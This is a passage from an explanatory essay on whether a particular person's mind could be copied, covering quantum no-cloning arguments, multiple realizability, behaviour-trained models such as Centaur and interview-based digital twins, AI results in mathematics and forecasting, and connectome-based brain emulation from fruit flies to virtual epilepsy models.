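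If Edelman was right, even a full record of Marta's experiences would not reveal which circuits hold what she learned, because that depends on the variants she happened to start with. But the results of selection are connections in her brain and their strengths, which someone could in principle measure.

### Brain states that nobody can copy

The replies to Epstein, Hiesinger and Edelman all assume that the present state of a brain is something people could record. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), explored whether physics might forbid this. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, and the essay is mainly about free will, but it contains an argument about copying people:

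1. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state generally disturbs it.
2. Unknown quantum states influence which of a person's neurons fire, and so eventually what the person does.
3. Those states are part of what makes someone that particular person.
4. So nobody can make an exact duplicate of a person and leave the original unchanged.

The first premise is well established. Its first half is the no-cloning theorem, which has a short proof. A particle can be in a combination of two states, A and B, such as 0.6A + 0.8B. The squares of the numbers are the probabilities of finding each state, here 36% and 64%. Suppose a copying machine turns one particle in state A into two (AA), and one in state B into two (BB). Quantum mechanics requires the machine to act on each part of a combination separately, so it would turn 0.6A + 0.8B into

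0.6AA + 0.8BB

Measurements of these two particles would always agree. Two genuine copies would be independent of each other, and their joint state would be

(0.6A + 0.8B) × (0.6A + 0.8B) = 0.36AA + 0.48AB + 0.48BA + 0.64BB

Measurements of genuine copies would disagree 46% of the time (0.48² + 0.48²). The machine therefore copies A and B correctly but not their combination.

The theorem doesn't apply to states that someone already knows, since anyone who knows a state can prepare it again. Craig Gidney (2016), who writes about quantum computing, argues that a brain would therefore need a constant supply of new unknown states to resist copying. He imagines brains that exchange pairs of linked particles whenever they meet and later use them to confirm each other's identity. A copier could never finish learning the state of such a brain, because part of the necessary information would be in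 other people's heads. Gidney offers this as a thought experiment, and there is no evidence that brains do it.

Aaronson is himself sceptical of the overall picture, and he does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. He also distinguishes simulating a particular person's brain from simulating some brain-like entity, and the theorem would apply only to the first. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he treated it as nearly established that neurons and axons are the right level for explaining cognition. Quantum detail might matter for personal identity, and conceivably for consciousness and free will. His argument therefore still allows machines to reach human-level ability and reproduce typical human cognition.

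Individuality could limit predictions of one person's behaviour. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Aaronson suggests that if unknown quantum states tip a person's decisions, nobody could make well-calibrated forecasts of that person's choices far into the future without measurements that would change the person. The practical importance is unclear. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that a computer could still predict most of a person's decisions if the mind is mostly classical, meaning that quantum effects hardly influence it.

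Aaronson's test is whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer". A computer chip has one. Its voltages fluctuate, but its circuits treat every voltage in one range as 0 and every voltage in another as 1, so a copy needs only the zeros and ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons in a similar way in 1943, as devices that either turn on or don't. Real neurons fit this description less neatly, because synapses vary continuously in strength and neuromodulators can alter whole circuits.

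Chance at the molecular level can affect whether a neuron fires. A neuron fires when enough sodium channels open in its membrane, and each channel opens partly at random, so a few channels can determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in the brain would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, while neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to act. This counts against the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, but it does not refute Aaronson, whose argument requires only that tiny unknown influences grow into larger effects.

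The third premise is the weakest, because the brain seems to tolerate a lot of small-scale variation. Bartol and colleagues' study of rat tissue suggests that the brain sets the size of its synapses only to within about 8%. If so, a copy with errors of a few per cent might preserve everything the synapses store. Researchers have also disrupted a motor skill in mice by shrinking particular dendritic spines, which are vastly larger than a single sodium channel. These findings concern only synapses and one motor skill, so something else about a person could still depend on finer detail.

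A copy of Marta would still gradually diverge from her, as random events in the two brains led to different thoughts. But Marta also varies from day to day, as Linneweber and colleagues' flies did. A model whose predictions correlated with the flies' scores at about 0.75 would predict a fly's walking about as well as the fly's own score from another day. If the aim is to reproduce Marta's behaviour, it is fairer to expect a copy to match her as closely as she matches herself from day to day than to expect a perfect match.

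Aaronson considers the objection that unpredictability is too easy to add. Suppose a predictable program takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. Nobody could copy the whole system exactly, but the program hardly seems to have become an individual. Aaronson answers that the gerbil is separate from the program, because another source of random numbers could replace it and the program would work as before. Whether a brain's noise could be separated from its thinking in the same way is an empirical question.

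In the comments on Aaronson's blog post *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy also objected that people compute their decisions from memories and desires, so unpredictability is a strange thing to prize. Aaronson replied that people often have good reasons for each of two options, and that the choice between them may not follow from anything knowable beforehand.

Kosoy then imagined a scientist who secretly replaces the unknown quantum states in a baby's brain with states he has on file. The baby, Alice, grows up and marries, and nobody notices anything unusual. The scientist could in principle copy Alice, but it would be odd for her husband to conclude that she was not a person. The example is a good argument against the idea that being impossible to copy is what makes someone a person, but it leaves open whether ordinary people, whose states nobody has on file,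 can be copied exactly.

### What billions of different brains have in common

Individuality can also support the opposite conclusion. Like Marta and Rui, billions of people have brains wired differently from one another, and nearly all of them can hold a conversation, make plans and learn a trade. No one person's exact wiring can therefore be necessary for those abilities.

This reasoning is sound, but it does not show that wiring is unimportant. Working brains may display only a small part of the possible variety in wiring, as the working circuits did in Prinz and colleagues' simulations. Hiesinger remarks in the interview that we see only the "winners" of evolution's experiments. Shuffling Marta's synapses at random would almost certainly destroy her abilities, even though Rui manages well with a different arrangement.

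Some philosophers go further and hold that a mind does not need a brain. The idea of multiple realizability comes largely from Hilary Putnam's 1967 paper *Psychological Predicates*. Putnam was arguing against the theory that each kind of mental state is one kind of physical brain state. If pain were a particular physical state, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could be in that same state. Putnam thought it more plausible that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other mental states. Anything with the right organisation could then be in pain, whatever it was made of. Putnam later gave up this account, though many philosophers still accept some version of it.

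Differences between people do little to support this larger claim. All human brains consist of neurons and glia, use the same neurotransmitters, grow under similar genetic rules and develop inside a living body. Variation in wiring shows that human cognition does not need any one wiring pattern, but it cannot show whether cognition needs these shared features. Comparing more people would not help, because they would all have the same features.

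Marta's and Rui's brains may also not be different realizations in the relevant sense. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizations* (2000), compares corkscrews. Steel and aluminium corkscrews that work the same way differ only in a detail that does not affect the job, while a lever corkscrew and one with a plain handle remove the cork by different means. Two people's visual areas may be more like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, since hyperalignment can convert much of one person's pattern of responses into another's.

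Crows solve some problems about as well as apes do, although their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. This is evidence that such problem-solving does not require a layered cortex. But crows and octopuses also have neurons and synapses, so studying them cannot show whether those are necessary. Only a system without neurons can show that an ability does not require them, and each ability has to be tested separately. Calculators have shown this for arithmetic, and machines that learn have shown it for a growing list of other tasks.

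A thought experiment about gradual replacement avoids comparing different brains. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of Marta's neurons with an electronic device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. The surgeon then replaces a second neuron, and eventually all of them, and Marta still refuses to lend her brother money. If such devices were possible, her behaviour would not depend on living cells. But each device would have to match its neuron's chemical signals, its changes with learning and its ability to form new synapses, and the thought experiment assumes that this can be done.

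The devices would also have to match Marta's own neurons, because devices that matched Rui's would give her different memories. A billion differently wired people can all have human abilities, but each has a different mind. We would expect this variety if people didn't need their particular wiring to think in general but did need it to be who they are.

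## Models built from human behaviour

Researchers can train a model on what people write, choose and say instead of measuring their brains. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. The writers all had differently wired brains, and the model learns without a connectome of any of them.

### Expert results in mathematics and forecasting

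In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs.

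MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude therefore contributed at an expert level to one of the hardest problems in mathematics, though the result doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

Machines have also caught up with experts at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points in about 94% of such contests, so this one was effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. In July 2026 the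 organisation behind another forecasting test drew a similar conclusion, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.)

In these two fields, a machine can perform at an expert level without a copy of anyone's wiring. This doesn't show whether it gets there by anything like human thought. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages. No mathematician could hold such an argument in mind, but a finished proof is weak evidence of how its author found it. A forecast is even weaker evidence of how it was made. Marta might put the chance of rain at 70% after looking at the sky, while a program might reach the same figure by averaging several weather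 reports.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Human mistakes and habits offer a better test of resemblance. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They also compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what the participant chose.

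The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They added 0.15% as many new numbers and trained only those. During training, the model read a participant's record up to a certain point and gave a probability for each possible next choice. The training then adjusted the new numbers to make the participant's actual choices more probable.

The score for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. A model that gives two options 50% each scores 0.69, and one that gives the chosen option 64% scores about 0.44.

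Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices these remaining participants made (an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44), compared with 56% (0.58) for Llama without the extra training and 57% (0.56) for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

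Predicting new people in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test, so the team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One changed the story from spaceships to magic carpets but kept the same task. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. In another, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards. Psych-101 had similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98.

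The logic questions, based on a law school admission test, were the hardest of these tests because Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Training on other experiments had helped, but Centaur still predicted most answers poorly, since a score of 1.65 means it typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of only 19%.

Centaur also captured some of the variation among people. In one experiment, some people repeat whichever choice was just rewarded, others work out which first step leads to which result, and many combine the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur make all the choices itself, different runs produced all three patterns.

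### Does Centaur think like people?

Many cognitive scientists were unconvinced. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it, and that explanation is the main goal of their field. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a real theory of cognition rules some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones. But if some population did remember long lists better, the method behind Centaur could probably learn to predict its behaviour too.

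Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on simple economic games, where it correctly predicted 64% of human players' moves but only 35% of an artificial player's. People had also predicted the artificial player less well. This indicates that Centaur resembles the people it learned from, but it doesn't show that the method would have failed to learn from a population with stranger behaviour, which Orr and colleagues doubt.

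Their objection is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory of the mind. It matters less if the goal is only to replicate typical human cognition, because a machine can reproduce something without explaining it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* using the example of AlphaFold, a program that accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

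It matters more for replication if Centaur doesn't behave like people. In a 2025 Science news story, critics noted that it could respond faster than a person can and recall far more digits. Limited memory is one of the best-known constraints on human thought, and a model that can recall so many digits doesn't share it.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which it had predicted people best, and it still beat the specialised models on all four. Given only a list of the participant's earlier choices, it beat them on two. Centaur did better with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but much of its success probably comes from patterns in the choices, such as people's tendency to repeat their last choice.

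Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, and Centaur largely did not follow it. This result is harder to interpret because the participants had never received that order, and their records showed them pressing other keys. Predicting other keys was therefore reasonable for a model meant to predict the participants' choices.

Namazova and colleagues point out that a model can predict a person well and still behave nothing like them when it makes its own choices. Suppose Marta plays 100 rounds on two slot machines. The left one pays better for the first 50 rounds and the right one after that. She plays the left machine 55 times, notices the change and plays the right one 45 times. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be correct in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the same model plays by itself and starts on the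 left, it will play the left machine in every round.

They gave Centaur a similar task. It predicted the choices of a simple learning program better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less well to the change, and in some runs it never adapted. The prediction part therefore did not compare Centaur directly with people. In a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

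The two teams also disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of rounds left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The teams used different measures, so Centaur may match people's overall results without reproducing the pattern the task was designed to reveal.

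Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) replied in September with *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. The group included some of Centaur's makers and one of Namazova's co-authors. They used Centaur to search for theories that people could read and test. Language models designed experiments, Centaur took the place of the participants, and the language models then rewrote whichever of two competing theories fitted Centaur's choices less well. In the experiments, Centaur chose between two products based on up to five ratings, some more reliable than others.

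The system began with two well-known theories of how people use ratings to choose between products. In one, people decide by the most reliable rating on which the products differ. In the other, they choose the product that scores higher on more of the ratings. After 25 rounds, the best new theory combined elements of existing ones. It proposes that people check the ratings in order of reliability and stop if one difference stands out enough. If none does, they add up all the differences, giving more weight to more reliable ratings.

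The team then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The new theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two starting theories. Theories that the system had developed with human participants were off by about 13, but it had derived them from these same ten experiments.

So a model can help researchers find an explanation without providing one itself. But this was a single run on one kind of choice, similar to those Centaur was trained on. Each choice was also independent of the last, so the problems Namazova and colleagues found with sequences of choices could not arise. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves further from the training data.

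### Interviews with a thousand people

Centaur adapts to an individual only through the choices that person has already made in the experiment. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) suggests asking recent versions to play a particular kind of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, but many people would fit that description.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to answer the General Social Survey as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. The survey covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

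The original 2024 version reported an accuracy of 85%, compared with about 70% for simulations given only demographic facts such as age, sex and race. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers that matched. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency.

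Suppose Marta answers 100 questions, and two weeks later she gives the same answer to 80 of them. If a model matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

Marta's consistency with her own earlier answers is a fair benchmark for a model, but a model can exceed it. Suppose she gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 110% (90/82).

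### The majority-answer problem

A more serious problem is that a model can score well without any information about Marta. Suppose a program predicts that everyone will give the most popular answer to each question, and Marta gave that answer to 60 of the 100. The program's normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. It would make the same predictions for Rui, so it captures nothing about either of them as individuals.

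The model that scored 85% is only ten points better than the popular choice. We can judge how much it has learned about Marta by how much it closes the gap between the 60 answers that the popular choice gets right and the 80 that she repeats. It gets eight more answers right than the popular choice, which is 40% of that 20-answer gap.

Park and colleagues' 2026 revision includes this comparison. It uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the share of answers that matched. The last two columns below apply the two calculations from Marta's example to those results.

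| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress from majority answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

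Demographic facts were almost useless for telling individuals apart, even though simulations built from them reached a normalised accuracy of 76%. Interviews and surveys helped much more. A simulation built from demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time, but it agreed 75% of the time with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. A simulation built from both interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time, so it had captured something individual.

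Some of this success came from doing little more than looking up the answer. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with interview questions, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

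Longer interviews may not add much. When the team deleted 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of answers, keeping about three-quarters of their advantage over always predicting the majority answer. Other people's data helped more. A different language model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, matched 75.2%.

The extra information from interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices about real money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. The error was 0.28 when everyone was simply predicted to make the average choice. The participants' own choices shifted by only 0.21 over two weeks, which leaves some room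 for better predictions.

### Digital twins and new questions

Other researchers have built what they call digital twins by giving a language model a long record of one person's answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a public dataset for this purpose, with answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering. The first twins were 72% accurate on unseen questions, or 88% after normalisation, but the study did not compare them with simulations based only on demographic facts.

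For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and gave their digital twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one-sixth of the range and scored 0.833.

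The twins averaged 0.748 on this measure, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same language model with no personal information. With only 14 demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, so hundreds of further answers from each person made no significant difference.

Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with people's answers for each outcome. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone. The additional answers helped on this measure, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Some of the mismatch must come from people answering inconsistently, which would limit the accuracy of any twin.

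Park and colleagues' original study had reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose nearly everyone rates honesty at 6 or 7 out of 7 and queueing at 1 or 2. A model that predicts 6.5 for honesty and 1.5 for queueing for everyone will correlate highly with each person's ratings, even though it can't predict whether Marta minds queueing more than Rui does. Only a comparison across people can test whether a model predicts such differences.

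The two teams' results still seem to conflict, since a rich record greatly improved Park and colleagues' survey predictions but hardly improved Peng and colleagues' accuracy. The teams used different language models and scoring methods, so no single explanation is certain, but the kind of question probably matters. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes and circumstances that people often describe in an interview, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies put people in new situations. Park and colleagues' economic games also put people in new situations, and the interviews did not improve those predictions either.

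Both teams also found that their digital twins chose more rationally than people do, and Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than the people they modelled. The twins therefore differed from typical human cognition as well as from particular individuals.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accepts that every twin leaves out part of the person, and aims only for answers realistic enough to be useful. That may be enough for market research, where a company wants to know how customers respond on average. A convincing imitation of Marta would have to meet a higher standard. *Identity from the Outside* points out that Park and colleagues compared recorded answers to surveys and tasks, but did not test whether someone close to a participant could tell the simulation from the person in conversation, or whether the likeness would last as the person changed. A twin that matched Marta's opinions on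 taxes and religion might still differ from her on whether to lend her brother the money.

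## Models built from a person's brain

An emulation would start from Marta's brain instead of her answers. Its makers would have to record her brain activity while she was alive, preserve and image the tissue after her death, trace the wiring, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the resulting model on a computer and test it against the original. At each step, some of the information could come from Marta, and the rest would have to come from other people or animals.

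### Recording a living brain

Recordings of neural activity show how strongly neurons affect one another, which a wiring diagram alone does not. Researchers can also test the finished model against them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of up to a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, taken twice a second. But the method requires adding genes that make neurons glow when active and putting a window in the skull, so researchers can't use it on people.

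During brain operations, surgeons can briefly insert a thin silicon probe to record neurons. In a study of eight patients, a single probe recorded at most about 100 neurons, roughly one in every 860 million in the brain, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Scanners cover the whole brain but can't distinguish single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

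Most of a model's assumptions about the activity of Marta's cells would therefore come from elsewhere. One source is tissue that surgeons have removed from other patients. Researchers can keep slices of it alive, inject current into single cells and measure how the cells fire.

It is unclear how much data from other brains helps in modeling one individual's brain. One team trained a program to predict activity across the brain of a single zebrafish larva, which has about 100,000 neurons. Adding recordings from two other larvae did not improve the predictions. This was only one attempt, and a better method might succeed.

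### Imaging 1.2 million cubic millimetres

Next, a chemical fixative preserves the tissue, and microscopes photograph it slice by slice. The images show Marta's own synapses, but the procedure destroys her brain, so nobody could repeat it if something went wrong.

The cubic millimetre of cortex from the epilepsy patient took up about 1.4 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution it would take up

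1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes

This is 1.7 zettabytes, enough to fill 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by assuming two bytes for every cube of tissue 10 nanometres wide. With cubes 25 nanometres wide, they get 128 to 180 exabytes, less than a tenth as much, but the thinnest branches would be harder to follow. The best recent compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes.

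Imaging a whole human brain may be a bigger problem than storing the images. At current speeds, an electron microscope covers four cubic millimetres a year, so about 30,000 of them would need a decade to image the brain.

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first *C. elegans* connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are much larger than a larva's, so they would cost more at today's prices. Another 165-fold fall would bring the $8.6 trillion total down to about $52 billion.

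MIT's McGovern Institute cites an estimate that mapping the connectome of a mouse, whose brain is about 3,000 times smaller than a human's, will take another 10 to 15 years.

Other kinds of microscopy may be faster. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue until a light microscope can show synapses, and labels can mark particular proteins. Researchers can also give each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, which lets software match fragments of the same cell. However, the barcodes require adding genes to the living brain, which would be hard to justify in a person.

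Tracing the images would produce a map of which of Marta's neurons connect to which, the most individual part of the model. Tracing errors could hide some of that individuality, as they do in maps of the fly's compass circuit.

### Filling in the cells

Electron microscopy would miss most of the receptors and ion channels in Marta's cells. Expansion microscopy can now label about 20 proteins in a sample, but nobody has done this for a whole mammalian brain. Marta's emulators would probably fill in the missing values with averages for each type of cell.

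A model built by averaging several brains can fail even when each of those brains works. Suppose a neuron fires properly only if the densities of two ion channels, multiplied together, come to about 4. Marta's neuron has densities of 1 and 4, and Rui's has 4 and 1, so both work. The average neuron has 2.5 of each, which gives 6.25, so it misfires. *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) describes simulations in which a group of model neurons all fired in the same pattern, but a neuron with their average properties did not.

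A model that combined Marta's wiring with cells averaged across many people might therefore not behave like Marta or anyone else. Its makers could adjust the cells until the model matched her recordings. But because of degeneracy, many different settings could match the same recordings, and only some would make the model respond to something new as she would.

### Running the model and testing it

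Computers can already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one, the Digital Twin Brain, with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. On about 14,000 graphics processors, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one day would take two to four months. After the team tuned the simulation to match real functional MRI signals, its activity correlated with them at 0.75 across the cortex.

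The simulation is the size of a human brain, but its individual synapses don't match any real person's. The team used scans to estimate how likely one small block of tissue is to connect to another, and the computer filled in connections at those rates. The main obstacle to copying an actual human brain is the lack of data.

Researchers can test an emulation of an animal by comparing it with recordings they did not use to build it. They can also silence the same neurons in the model and in a living animal and see whether both change in the same way. Imaging would have destroyed Marta's brain, so the testers would need recordings and answers collected beforehand. The model's internal activity would also have to match her scans, because a language model trained on interviews might reproduce many of her answers without having anything like her brain.

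### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly shows how far a wiring diagram can go without detailed knowledge of the cells. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 neurons from the connectome of one female fly. In their model, each pulse shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron by

s × n × W

where s is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, n is the number of synapses in the connection, and W is the effect of a single synapse. The voltage gradually leaks back to its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold first.

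Suppose W is 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. An excitatory neuron with 20 synapses raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 6 millivolts, and an inhibitory neuron with eight synapses lowers it by 2.4. If both fire together, the voltage rises by only 3.6 millivolts and the receiving neuron doesn't fire. If the excitatory neuron fires again before much of that increase has leaked away, the receiving neuron fires.

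The team fitted only one number, W, and used the same value for every synapse in the brain. They simulated sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second and adjusted W until a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took the excitatory and inhibitory labels from software that predicts a neuron's neurotransmitter, and the other electrical properties from earlier studies.

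The researchers then used the model to predict which neurons respond to different tastes, which ones make a fly extend its mouthparts or groom its antennae, and what happens when particular neurons are silent. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. An announcement reposted by Human Progress gives 95% for predictions of motor behaviour, which may be a different measure.

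This is good evidence that synapse counts contain much of the information needed to explain simple reflexes, but it isn't evidence that the model copied an individual fly. The mapped fly was dead, so the experiments used other flies, and the model could succeed only at predicting what flies have in common.

The model also leaves a lot out. Its neurons are silent until stimulated. It has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons.

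The simulated fly's synapses never change, so it cannot form new memories. Unlike a living fly, it would respond to a smell the same way even after a thousand shocks had followed that smell. It may also lack some of the original fly's memories, because the team gave every synapse the same strength, which erased any memories that depended on the strength of individual synapses rather than their number.

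### A virtual fly that walks

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The company claimed it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body and produced several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). The article contrasts this with earlier projects that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, instead of brain data.

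However, The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its brain model to the body. This makes the walking hard to interpret, because the trained part might be producing most of it. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga argues that a random network connected to the same body in this way might walk too.

*The digital sphinx*, a preprint reviewed at eLife, gives an example that supports Turaga's point. The researchers linked the connectome of *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body through a trainable interface and used reinforcement learning to match the leg movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked even though worms have no legs, so walking can't show that a brain model is accurate. A fairer test would be to shuffle the fly's connections, repeat the same training and see whether the result got worse.

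Other critics wanted evidence about the model's internal workings. In the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston asks whether the virtual fly showed the moving "bump" of activity seen in a real fly's compass circuit. He also asks how the brain controlled the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation research, argues that testers must check whether the simulated neurons reproduce known rhythms.

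Some of the doubts came from Eon itself and one of its advisers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes the adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

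A connectome published in June 2026 maps how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). With it, modellers could rely less on a trained interface, though they would still have to add learning.

### Virtual brain twins

Doctors can't wait for a complete connectome, and for some purposes they may not need one. A virtual brain twin is a model of one living person's brain at the scale of regions. A typical version calculates how the activity of each region changes from moment to moment:

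change in xᵢ = f(xᵢ, θᵢ) + G × Σ Cᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of region i, and f is a rule for how a region behaves on its own. Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from region j to region i, taken from the person's diffusion MRI, and G scales all the links. The modellers adjust θᵢ, which might stand for how excitable the region is, until the simulated activity resembles the person's. The links and the adjusted values are specific to the person, while f is the same for everyone.

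The best-developed medical use of these models is in epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons may remove the area where seizures begin, but first they have to find it. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, a method from Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille, combines a patient's scans with seizure recordings from electrodes in the brain to build a model of that patient's brain. Software then estimates which regions must be abnormally excitable for the model to reproduce the seizures.

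Makhalova and colleagues (2022) tried the method on the records of 53 patients and compared the results with clinicians' judgement. The clinicians had also identified 64% of the regions the model flagged, but the model found only 44% of the clinicians' regions. If the clinicians had marked 25 regions, for example, the model would have flagged about 17, of which 11 would have matched the clinicians' choices.

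The clinicians could be wrong too, so the results of surgery are a better test. Among patients whose seizures stopped after surgery, 77% of the regions the model flagged matched the clinicians'. Patients who still had seizures had more regions that only the model had flagged and the surgeons had left in place. This suggests that the model sometimes finds tissue that clinicians miss, but only 28 of the patients had surgery, and their doctors had not used the model to plan it.

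The French trial EPINOV was designed to test in 356 patients whether using the model improves the results of surgery. It was still under way in 2023. A benefit to patients would be much stronger evidence for the model than agreement with old records.

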